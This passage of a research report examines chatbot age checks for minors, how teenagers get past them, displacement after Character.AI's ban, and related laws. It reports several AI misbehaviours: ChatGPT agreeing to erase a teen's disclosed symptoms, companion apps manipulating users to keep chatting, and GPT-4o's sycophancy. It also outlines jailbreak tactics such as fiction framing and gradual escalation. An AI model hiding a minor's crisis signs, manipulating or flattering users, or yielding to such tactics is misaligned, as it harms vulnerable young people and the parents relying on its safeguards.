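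That reply is hard to assess because the industry has no single standard for this kind of inference. A 12% miss rate is far lower than that of the Australian face checks at 16, which passed 73% of 15-year-olds, but far higher than that of the best face checks with a buffer. The figure may also be out of date, since OpenAI has said it keeps refining the model, and it could have lowered its threshold since.

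### Accounts that never switched

Common Sense Media tested the system from the outside in September 2026. Its testers opened several accounts, gave their age as 19, and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing their parents' permission or a ride. Finally, they said outright that they were 13 and in middle school.

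None of the accounts moved to the teen version or had to verify an age, even though ChatGPT's replies correctly referred to the user as a 13-year-old. Common Sense Media warns that this could mislead parents. A father who reads a reply mentioning his daughter's age may reasonably assume that the teen protections are on.

A 12% miss rate alone doesn't easily explain this result. If the system had an independent 12% chance of missing each account, it would miss all three only about 0.2% of the time. The test accounts were probably harder to identify than those of most minors. They had little history, listed an age of 19, and were used by adults who sent around 140 prompts a day. The account of a real 13-year-old who had used ChatGPT for a year might look quite different.

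It is also unclear which minors the 12% covers. If it includes teenagers who gave their real age, the miss rate could be much higher among those who lied, the only group for whom the prediction matters.

None of this fully excuses the result. OpenAI says it uses the topics people discuss, and a user directly saying they are 13 is about as strong a signal as a conversation can contain. OpenAI also promised to choose the safer version when it is uncertain, and a week of activity that contradicts the stated age seems to qualify. OpenAI may react slowly on purpose, since people joke, write fiction and share accounts with their children. In that case, a minor could spend at least a week in the adult version before the system acted, which is long enough to have the kind of crisis conversation the teen version is supposed to handle.

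### What small error rates mean for a large service

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who are minors and 800 million who are adults, which is roughly the scale of ChatGPT. Its system misses 12% of the minors, which is the Journal's figure, and flags 2% of the adults as minors, which is a figure invented for this example.

| | Adult mode | Teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 12 million | 88 million |
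| Adults | 784 million | 16 million |

The system flags only one adult in 50 as a minor, but there are eight times as many adults as minors, so the adults it flags outnumber the minors it misses. Adults make up about 15% of the 104 million people in teen mode.

Accuracy across all users is a poor measure of an age check. The system classifies 872 million of 900 million people correctly, or 97%, but a system that treated every user as an adult would be right 89% of the time without protecting any minors. A company should publish its rates of missed minors and flagged adults separately.

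Suppose the company lowers its threshold to catch more minors. The rates below are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which each further reduction in missed minors adds more flagged adults than the last.

| Minors missed | Adults flagged | Missed minors | Flagged adults | Adults' share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 12 million | 16 million | 15% |
| 6% | 6% | 6 million | 48 million | 34% |
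| 3% | 15% | 3 million | 120 million | 55% |

The strictest setting protects nine million more minors than the most lenient one, but it flags 104 million more adults, or about 12 for each additional minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a flagged adult loses and how easily they can correct the mistake.

OpenAI has not published the share of adults it misclassifies as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults who were put in teen mode, including long-time subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people who are classified correctly have no reason to complain.

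### The privacy cost of correcting mistakes

An inference system has to analyze the behavior of every user to find the minors, including the 800 million adults in the example. Many people object to this more than to showing an ID. Lueks and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which about 16% of adults were comfortable with a service tracking their online activity to guess their age, compared with 38% for a face or voice scan and about two-thirds for showing an ID.

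When the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult has to hand over more personal data to correct the error. TechRadar quoted one user who said they would cancel their subscription and delete their account rather than provide a selfie. Others suspected that OpenAI was using teen safety to introduce identity checks for everyone.

OpenAI's arrangement reduces some of these risks. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives neither. But OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than the yes or no that TechRadar described when the system launched. Persona also still holds a lot of sensitive material. If all 16 million flagged adults in the example verified at an even pace over a year, Persona would hold selfies or IDs from about 300,000 people on an average day.

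Young adults are probably the most affected when a service mistakes adults for minors. An 18-year-old student writes about many of the same things as a 17-year-old, so age prediction is more likely to flag them as a minor. They are also likely to look too young to pass a face check with a buffer, so they would need an ID check, if they have an ID. An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to predict their age from their behavior can opt out only by giving their face or documents to another company, Persona, and only if their account is eligible.

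In a better design, a trusted organization could check someone's age once and give them a cryptographic token that proves they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. In the Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, people of all ages were most comfortable with such tokens. The organization would still have to see an ID, but the services the person uses afterwards would not.

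Researchers have studied these privacy problems more than the mistakes that cause them. Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 46 discussed privacy and data protection, while 25 discussed accuracy, error or fairness. Few identified who is responsible when a service wrongly excludes a young person, or what that person can do about it.

### What each method is accurate enough for

Self-declaration is good enough for choosing default settings when users have no reason to lie. It is a reasonable way to put most 14-year-olds into a teen version that they don't mind using. It becomes much less reliable once the adult version offers something teenagers want, and it shouldn't be the only barrier to sexual content or to a chatbot that a child is already attached to.

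Age inference is accurate enough to turn on protections that an adult can tolerate and easily reverse, and to identify accounts that need a closer check. It isn't accurate enough to close an account without appeal, or to reassure parents that a child with a false birthdate will get the right version. Until OpenAI publishes better results, parents should assume that a teenager who registered as an adult is using the adult version.

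Face estimation with a buffer can let most people over 30 into an adult service without an ID while keeping out nearly all 14-year-olds. The best software also stops the great majority of 17-year-olds if the service limits retries. Face estimation can't tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and the Australian results suggest that it shouldn't be the only check on whether someone is over 13 or 16. General-purpose audio models are not yet reliable enough for any of these decisions.

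Verification is the only one of the four methods that can enforce a limit at exactly 18. The loss of privacy is easiest to justify when missing even a few minors would do serious harm and people without documents would lose little by not being able to use the service. A service for explicit role-play probably meets both conditions, but a homework helper doesn't.

Developers of a chatbot for the general public will usually have to combine these methods and accept that they will miss some minors, so the chatbot's adult mode also needs to respond safely when a user says she is 13.

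## How do people get around each kind of response?

A 13-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT has to lie once, when she enters her birthdate. If she then wants a reply that the model was trained not to give, she has to find a way around that training, and may have to do so again in the next conversation. Both are *circumvention*, which means getting the restricted access or behavior from the same service despite the safeguard. The term doesn't cover accidental classification errors or switching to a different service.

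### Getting past an age check

*Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (BMG Research, 2026), which the UK government commissioned, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got around an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. Among those who had succeeded, 63% said they had pretended to be someone older. When asked how they had pretended, 45% of this older-posing group mentioned a false date of birth, 11% a parent's or relative's ID, and 6% altered images or disguises.

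These figures include checks where a child only has to tick a box. Children seem to get around stronger checks much less often. According to *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around checks that ask for a face scan, photo ID or credit card, but only 5% had done so in the past year. The true figure is probably higher, since children may not want to admit this to a researcher.

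A child can also get past a stronger age check if an adult completes it. An older brother can do it for his sister, or a family can share an account that a parent has verified. Ofcom describes both but has no reliable estimate of how common they are. Improving the face scan wouldn't help, because the face belongs to an adult.

Other people show the camera something besides their own live face, such as a picture of an adult video-game character. The trade association for age-check companies told Ofcom that such tricks typically work only where a service has disabled or weakened key safeguards, such as *liveness detection*, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. The association has an interest in saying so, but some services have been careless. In Australia, SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* reported that platforms were letting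 users scan their faces as many times as they liked.

### What the UK's VPN figures show

A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user appear to be in another country, which helps them get around a check that applies only in some countries. The UK's duties to protect children online took effect in July 2025, requiring services to introduce strong age checks for the most harmful content. The number of people using VPN apps rose immediately. Ofcom now estimates 2.2 million daily users, compared with 1.2 million before the duties took effect. Its earlier estimate, based on another supplier's data, had shown use falling back after a brief spike.

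The extra million users may be mostly adults who don't want to show their ID to a pornography site. The app data doesn't distinguish adults from children, and surveys of children suggest a smaller effect. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, December 2025) found no evidence that children were turning to VPNs to avoid the new checks. In March 2026, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people.

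BMG Research found that 10% of children had at some point used a tool that changes their apparent location to get past a check. It also found that 54% of child VPN users had started within the past year. This could be a response to the checks, or children could be reaching the age when they take up VPNs. Many children have a VPN for ordinary reasons. The most common reason was to keep their activity private, and 43% of current users said a parent paid for their VPN.

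### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and again about three months after.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
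| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but use hardly changed. Some platforms work without logging in, and children can borrow someone else's account. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, later reported a similar finding from a study in which 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months after the ban began.

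Most Australian teenagers who kept their accounts didn't need to be good at evading age checks. When eSafety asked children why they still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said the account listed an age of 16 or above, and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age incorrectly. VPNs and help from parents were less common. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how well children could get past a check that every platform applied.

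A child whose account is removed can open a new one or use another they already have. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by December 6, 2026, but this figure doesn't show how many children were kept off. In March, eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* criticized platforms for doing too little to prevent new under-16 accounts.

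### How much of this applies to chatbots?

None of these figures is specifically about chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that social media and chatbots are very different and that lawmakers shouldn't copy age checks and bans from one to the other. Ambrose wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes age checks for all users.

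The evidence on false birthdates probably applies well to chatbots, because a child can also enter a false birthdate on a chatbot's sign-up form. The evidence on VPNs applies only where a chatbot's rules differ by country, since a VPN doesn't help teenagers get around restrictions that a company applies everywhere.

Motives for getting around a ban may differ more between social media and chatbots. Social media is less attractive when your friends aren't on it, so a rule that removes some children also gives the rest less reason to stay. There are early signs of this in Australia, where the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, according to eSafety. A companion chatbot is just as attractive to a teenager whose friends don't use it. Peer pressure would therefore do less to reinforce a chatbot ban, and a teenager attached to one character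 would have a strong reason to regain access.

### Getting around a model's behavior

Users who already have access can try to get a forbidden reply by rephrasing the request so that it looks harmless, or by presenting it as fiction, which exploits the model's training in writing stories. They can also escalate gradually, asking in each message for only slightly more than the model has already given.

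Common Sense Media built some of these workarounds into its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. A 13-year-old persona asked about self-harm and was redirected, then asked again as if for a school project and later as if for an ordinary household task. A 16-year-old persona with an eating disorder replaced refused questions with more innocent ones about illness. The kind of persistence one might expect from a real teenager mostly failed to get the most dangerous content.

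Fiction worked better as a workaround. Common Sense Media could use the same method to get ChatGPT to exceed its limits on violent role-play both before and after the teen version launched.

In one simple workaround, a tester told ChatGPT about not sleeping for three days and hearing voices, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it and not tell anyone. ChatGPT replied, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory," though it also recommended speaking to an adult. Erasing the record broke OpenAI's rule against helping minors hide symptoms.

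In OpenAI's test with an adaptive simulated user, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke a self-harm rule. This is the best recent figure for a failure rate under deliberate pressure. It counts messages, so the share of conversations with at least one failure was probably higher. It is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use today, because the simulated user was trying to cause failures and OpenAI has since released newer models.

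### Many failures involve no evasion

A 15-year-old who asks her AI boyfriend to keep her suicidal thoughts secret is telling it how she feels, not trying to get around a safeguard. A model could resist every known trick for bypassing its safeguards and still answer her badly.

Much of what Common Sense Media found involved no attempt to get around a safeguard. Most of the prompts that should have produced a crisis referral but didn't were things a worried teenager might write. ChatGPT also interrupted two conversations with unprovoked requests for feedback. It asked a tester posing as someone who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices which of two responses they preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked another tester for a rating on the App Store.

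A low circumvention rate doesn't show that a behavior fix works. A developer also needs to test how the model responds to people who are completely open about what is wrong, and for crisis conversations these tests are probably more important than circumvention tests.

### Study Hours and Quiet Hours

Two of ChatGPT's parental settings are useful to compare because the same testers tried to get around both. Quiet Hours is an access restriction that shuts down the app for a period the parent chooses. Study Hours, with its "@study" tag, is a system-level safeguard.

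Testers got around Study Hours immediately by deleting its tag once per chat, without having to find a setting or confirm anything. Often they didn't need to delete it, because 43% of responses on the 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on came with a pop-up that included the option "Show me the answer."

Quiet Hours was harder to get around. Common Sense Media found that a teenager couldn't open a chat at all, so editing a message or persuading the model wasn't possible. But the setting relied on the device's clock, so a teenager could regain access by changing the device's time zone to one outside the scheduled hours.

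The shutdown was stronger because it gave the teenager fewer ways around it, but both settings depended on something she controlled, just as an age check depends on the birthdate a user enters. Both look easy to fix. Common Sense Media recommends enforcing them by the parent's schedule instead of the device's clock, and removing the option to show the answer in Study mode. Neither change requires retraining the model. Study mode would still depend on the model behaving like a tutor, while shutting the app prevents it from giving bad answers.

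### Skill, repetition, spread and repair

The comparison below is a judgment from this evidence, since nobody has measured both kinds of circumvention in the same group of users.

| | Access restriction | Behavior fix |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Almost none for a false birthdate; more for a live face or ID check | Little for simple rephrasing or fiction; more for the most dangerous content |
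| Repetition | Usually once per account | Often again in each conversation |
| Spread | Easy: a working trick tends to work for everyone | Easy to copy, but less reliable |
| Repair | Fast for a software flaw; very hard for borrowed accounts | Fast for one known wording; slow for the underlying weakness |

The biggest difference is that a gate usually checks a user only once, so someone who lies successfully keeps their access, while a model has a new chance to respond well to every message. However, bad replies become more likely once a conversation has gone wrong.

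Tricks for age checks also spread easily. BMG Research found that children who had got around a check had most often learned how from friends or others their own age (50% in the report's summary, 59% in its body). Another 18% had learned from online videos. Copying a prompt is just as easy, but a model may not answer it the same way twice. When Common Sense Media sent the same homophobic insult from two accounts, ChatGPT joked along on one and explained on the other why the word could be disrespectful. This variation makes a copied prompt less reliable, but it also means a prompt that fails once may work on another try.

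With a software update, a company can limit face-scan attempts or stop relying on the device's clock. To fix the model's behavior, it can quickly filter a known wording, but a user can reword the request. Training the model to recognize the idea behind the request takes longer.

On balance, age gates are easier to get around permanently than trained behavior, which is easier to get around occasionally. But a false birthdate can get around both if the model is more careful only with accounts marked as under 18.

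### Is an evadable restriction worthless?

Determined teenagers will get around age limits, and people often dismiss the limits for that reason. The Australian government defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Drinking ages don't stop every teenager from drinking, but they make it less convenient. The comparison is fair in principle, though a drinking age would also do little if half the shops didn't check ages.

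Some evidence suggests that inconvenience helps with younger children. Ofcom tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds and found that 87% of their visits to pornography sites lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many gave up or moved on when they met a check. Five children had visited such sites both before and after the new duties took effect. Their combined visits to Pornhub, which had added an age check, fell from 122 to eight. The sample is tiny, though, and one 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub went on to try 25 different sites.

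Older teenagers seem harder to deter. In December 2025, about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks meant to keep them out. BMG Research found that 43% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got around a check, compared with 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds. Lueks and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines require services to judge a check's resistance to circumvention by what minors of the relevant age can do, so a check that is good enough for a 10-year-old may be useless for a 16-year-old.

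A more serious objection is that those who persist may be the ones most at risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers use a companion chatbot, and 10 who are deeply attached to it suffer 60% of the harm. If a restriction stops 20% of those 10 and 70% of the other 90, it removes 65 users but only 40% of the harm. The restriction still does considerable good, but the company shouldn't report the fall in teenage users as if it were the fall in harm.

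BMG Research found that 51% of children who had got around a check saw some kind of harmful content afterwards. The share was 64% for those who had ever used a VPN and 43% for those who hadn't. These figures are hard to interpret because evasion may have exposed the children to more harm, or children who look for riskier content may both evade more checks and see more of it.

Evasion could also make the users who remain harder to help. In Australia, the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the rule began, and eSafety found the change only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. A teenager who hides her chatbot use because it is forbidden may be less likely to tell a parent when a conversation frightens her. When BMG Research asked children who had got around checks what would discourage them, 39% chose having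 their parents notified. Notifying parents might deter a casual user, but it could lead a teenager in trouble to hide her use more carefully.

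## Where do users go, and what do they lose?

When a developer bars teenagers from a chatbot, some find a way back in, some give up chatbots and some move to another service. Critics of access restrictions worry most about those who move, arguing that some end up on services with weaker safeguards and that this can cancel the benefit of the restriction. That happens only if the added harm from the new services outweighs the benefit to teenagers who stop using chatbots.

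### After the Character.AI ban

The most direct evidence of displacement after Character.AI's ban comes from developers who hoped to profit from it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives, and that developers of small companion apps went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said the app's core users were roughly 16 to 25. Noé Campo, who launched Seewa AI in March, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting it.

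A third developer, Minh Luong, found OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Luong said the users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", though it's unclear how many arrived after the ban.

These apps are far smaller than the service the teenagers left. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users when Campo spoke to the Bureau, and OpenCharacter had about 100,000. The ban affected about two million people, so even if every user of both apps were an excluded teenager, they would make up only about 5% of those affected.

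Larger rivals could have taken in many more. Synaptic's *Market overviews* estimates 195 million visits to Character.AI's website in early 2026, compared with 97 million to JanitorAI and 49 million to PolyBuzz, two other services for role-play with AI characters. But these estimates cover users of all ages at a single point, and they don't show whether anyone moved.

Even a clear rise in a rival's traffic would be hard to interpret. The ban applied everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group of similar teenagers who kept their access. Adults also had their own reasons to leave, since Koebler reports that Character.AI had made its product worse.

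No study appears to have measured whether the ban reduced the total harm to teenagers across all the services they use. A researcher would have to follow the same teenagers across services and record both where they went and how they were doing. Ofcom's tracking of children's devices in the UK shows that researchers can follow children from one site to another.

### Is the substitute worse?

On some of the small apps, it probably is. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Many platforms only asked users to tick a box to confirm their age. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models with their safety training removed. Luong, who read many of the chats, called some of them disturbing.

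Privacy was worse too. Seewa AI told users that it encrypted all conversations, but Campo could read every one. The site's software had labeled about a third of users' uploaded photographs "intimate". Campo had also built a system that emailed people who hadn't replied for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

But the platforms teenagers move to should be compared with Character.AI as it was, not with a safe chatbot. Character.AI had itself hosted many suicide-themed characters. Julian De Freitas, a professor at Harvard Business School, analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most popular companion apps, including Character.AI, and found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user talking. Michael Robb notes in a presentation on AI companions that Common Sense Media rates several popular platforms, including Character.AI and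 Replika, "Unacceptable" for under-18s. A teenager who moves from one of these platforms to another may be no worse off.

Some teenagers will have moved to ChatGPT, which refuses explicit sexual role-play with users their age, and they may well be safer there. The average effect of displacement depends on how many went to each kind of service, and nobody has published those numbers.

### Searches after the pornography laws

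The closest measured case is a set of American state laws on pornography. Starting with Louisiana in January 2023, more than 20 states required sites with substantial adult content to check visitors' ages. In each state, Pornhub, the largest such site, complied or withdrew. XVideos, its biggest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to study where people went.

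They couldn't see visits, so they used Google searches. To estimate what searches would have looked like without a law, they used a version of the *synthetic control* method. For each state with a new law, this method builds a stand-in out of states without one where searches had been moving in the same way before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between the real state and its stand-in after the law took effect.

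| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (complied or withdrew) | −51% |
| XVideos (ignored the laws) | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |

Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but before the laws people searched for Pornhub about three times as often. In a state that started with 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, Pornhub would lose 153 searches and XVideos would gain 48. Displacement to XVideos would therefore offset just under a third of Pornhub's loss, and total searches for the two sites would fall by 26%.

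In an earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues reran the analysis with hundreds of combinations of dates, states and statistical methods. Pornhub searches fell in 98% of the estimates and XVideos searches rose in 98.6%. VPN searches rose less consistently, in about 81%.

The true offset could be larger. The two sites accounted for only about 40% of the market, and some people surely went to sites in the other 60%. Searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%, which fits with people looking for alternatives. People who turn on a VPN before searching may also appear to be in another state, which would exaggerate the fall in their home state. On the other hand, three months may be too short to show where people settle. Lang and colleagues mention that when TikTok faced a ban in the US, more than three million of its users moved to the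 Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days, but stayed only briefly.

For a company deciding about teenagers, the study's main weakness is that Google's data doesn't show anyone's age. Most of the people searching were probably adults. In nearly every state after Louisiana, Pornhub also blocked everyone instead of checking ages, so adults had no lawful way to keep using it there. Louisiana let people prove their age without revealing their identity, and the jump in VPN searches there faded quickly. One state is weak evidence, but it suggests that fewer people look for a way around an age check when they can pass it easily. That also matters for users' safety, because some VPNs, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks, according to the Phoenix Center, a think tank.

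Users can easily switch from one pornography site to another, but a teenager who has talked to the same AI character for a year can't find that character on another site. That loss might make her less likely to switch, or more determined to get back into the original site.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 programmers who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian users' output after the ban with the change among users in Austria, France and Spain, who still had access.

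When programmers in Italy lost access to ChatGPT, the overall output of experienced ones hardly changed, though they closed fewer reported problems, a task for which they may have relied on ChatGPT. Less experienced programmers produced more, and in the first two working days they were about 10% more likely than expected to record any output. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that these programmers had been losing time fixing ChatGPT's code, which was often wrong in 2023, or had found the chatbot distracting.

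People still cite the first version of this study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), for a 50% fall in Italian programmers' output. The 2024 version replaces that figure, which covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organization.

Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected that week.

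All of this evidence is about people getting around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on whether Italians switched to another chatbot, so their study can't show how much displacement a chatbot ban causes. It also covers adults who used ChatGPT for work, during a ban they could get around with a VPN. The study is more useful here for showing that people can badly want a tool back and still do no worse without it for a week.

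### What teenagers lose

Some teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. "I cried over it for days," one wrote on Reddit, in a post quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. A 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with her chatbots. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

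Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for such accounts systematically. They started with nearly 900,000 Reddit posts about AI chatbots, used keywords and a language model to pick out those that a teenager had probably written, and analyzed 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the posts it labeled as teenagers', but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written.

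Many of the writers valued what they got from chatbots. One practiced romantic conversations with a character and then found the courage to tell a crush. Another tried out new pronouns in a chat because it felt less awkward than with a person. Several found it easier to describe panic or painful memories through a fictional scene.

When these users wrote about age restrictions, they often accepted the aim. They wanted companies to block sexual content and set sensible limits for younger users, but keep the comfort and storytelling. One said the app had helped their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another had left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan. An age check can therefore leave a teenager without even a safer version of the service.

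The same posts describe what some teenagers would gain by stopping. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends to chat almost every day. Another kept choosing the chatbot over studying for exams, and a third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. The panic attack shows how much a ban would hurt that user, but it is also a good reason to think they shouldn't depend on the service.

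Moving doesn't necessarily make up for the loss. Some users copied old conversations into new accounts to keep the same characters. One user thought they could rebuild a character on another service but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Another was impatient enough to build their own version of the platform with an AI coding tool.

These accounts show what can happen but not how often it does. Namvarpour and colleagues searched specifically for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. A teenager who lost access in November and had forgotten about the chatbot by the end of December would have had little reason to post about it.

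### Losing a companion that is still there

A behavior fix can cause grief too. Replika is an app whose users typically talk to one character for months or years. In February 2023, its developer stopped the characters from doing erotic role-play. Users kept their accounts and characters, but many complained that the characters had turned cold, and some mourned them as if they had died. The next month, the developer restored the old behavior for people who had joined before February.

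Such changes can also drive people away. *Technically Love* (2026), which analyzed Reddit discussions of romance with AI, found complaints about filters and rules in nine communities, including "CharacterAIrunaways" and "CharacterAI_No_Filter". A developer that lets users stay but makes the model refuse too much may therefore still lose some of them.

OpenAI encountered the same attachment in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o's personality, and one user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection compared the update to an unwanted breakup. After the backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but has since retired it.

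This was the model that OpenAI had accidentally made sycophantic that April. People may have missed it partly because it agreed with them, so the strength of their protest is poor evidence of how much good it did them. A developer that treats every such protest as proof of harm will find it very hard to correct a model that is too agreeable. But the users' distress is real whatever caused it, and the developer can reduce it by changing how it switches them to a new model.

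### Cutting users off or tapering

Before the Character.AI ban took effect, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley warned that children who detached from an AI companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide (KQED, *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*). Character.AI did taper access by lowering daily limits, and it offered Stories so that teenagers could keep some contact with their favorite characters (TechCrunch, *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*).

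Even so, a daily limit isn't gradual for everyone. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on it. The first limit, two hours a day, cut a seven-hour user's time by more than 70% overnight. Someone who chatted for half an hour a day would have noticed nothing until the limit fell below 30 minutes. The heaviest users, who are probably the most attached, therefore had the most abrupt withdrawal. A limit set as a share of each person's usual time would have been gentler on them.

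Tapering also has drawbacks. It leaves children exposed for longer to whatever made the restriction necessary, which is hard to defend if a character is encouraging a child to hurt himself. It gives users time to find another service and copy their characters to it. It also works badly if the characters resist the separation. Users described characters that acted upset when told the user would be away for a while, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A company that plans to withdraw a companion slowly should first train it not to discourage users from leaving.

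No study seems to have compared tapering with immediate removal in similar users. The case for tapering rests on expert judgment and on users' requests for time and alternatives. Both seem good enough reasons to give several weeks' notice when the harm is emotional dependence, but to act at once on sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. In those urgent cases, the company can block the dangerous content first and taper the rest.

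Character.AI's adult users could still face a sudden loss of their own if the December sale falls through and the platform shuts down.

### How much worse would the substitute have to be?

A simple model shows when displacement cancels the benefit of a ban. Set the original harm to 1 and assume that it is spread evenly among users. Let *e* be the share of users who evade the ban and carry on as before, *d* the share who move elsewhere, and *k* the harm of the new service relative to the old one. Everyone else stops and suffers no further harm. The harm that remains is

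*e + dk*

and the ban does some good as long as this is below 1, which means

*k < (1 − e) / d*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of users evade the ban and 40% move to a substitute. The ban then reduces harm only if the substitute is less than twice as harmful as the original.

| Harm of the substitute (*k*) | Harm remaining after the ban |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 70% |
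| 1.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 140% |

If the substitute is 1.5 times as harmful, 80% of the harm remains after a ban. A behavior fix that cut harm by 30% and kept everyone on the service would leave 70%, so it would do better. The ban would do better if the substitute were less than 1.25 times as harmful. The choice between a ban and a fix can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how harmful the other services are, and nobody has measured that difference.

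A company could do both, but the combination isn't always better than the fix alone, because the safer the original service becomes, the more safety users lose when a ban sends them elsewhere. With the same numbers, the fix would protect the 20% who evade the ban, provided that it also covered accounts registered to adults. Total harm would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.74, slightly more than the 0.70 with the fix alone.

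The example favors the fix in one respect, because it assumes that no users leave out of annoyance. If a share *m* of users moved to the same substitute, the remaining harm would be 0.7(1 − *m*) + 1.5*m*. That reaches 80%, the same as under the ban, once one user in eight has left, so a fix that makes the model tiresome to use can lose its advantage.

If the teenagers at most risk are also the most likely to evade or move, *e* and *d* would be higher as shares of the harm than as shares of users. The pornography study gives only a rough idea of *d*. XVideos gained searches equal to about 16% of Pornhub's original total, so *d* would reach 0.4 only if other sites absorbed much more.

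The model also leaves out lost benefits, such as those to a teenager who practiced telling a crush how they felt, or to one who could describe panic only through a story. The ban spares the 40% who stop from the harm, but it also takes away these benefits, most of which they would keep under the behavior fix.

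## What do laws and courts push developers to do?

Legislators have begun to limit a developer's choice between excluding teenagers and changing how its chatbot treats them. Their rules can require a developer to keep minors out, or to change how a chatbot behaves toward minors or toward everyone. New York's S9051B is the most sweeping American example. California has two laws, SB 243 and SB 1119, and Australia has binding industry codes. Congress has been considering a ban called the GUARD Act.

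| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must minors stay out? | Behavior toward minors | Behavior toward everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Signed; starts January 1, 2027 | No, but a developer may exclude them | Twelve prohibited features | The same twelve, until the developer checks a user's age |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026; SB 1119 deletes part of it | No | AI notices, break reminders, no sexually explicit material | Suicide protocol; AI notice if users could be misled |
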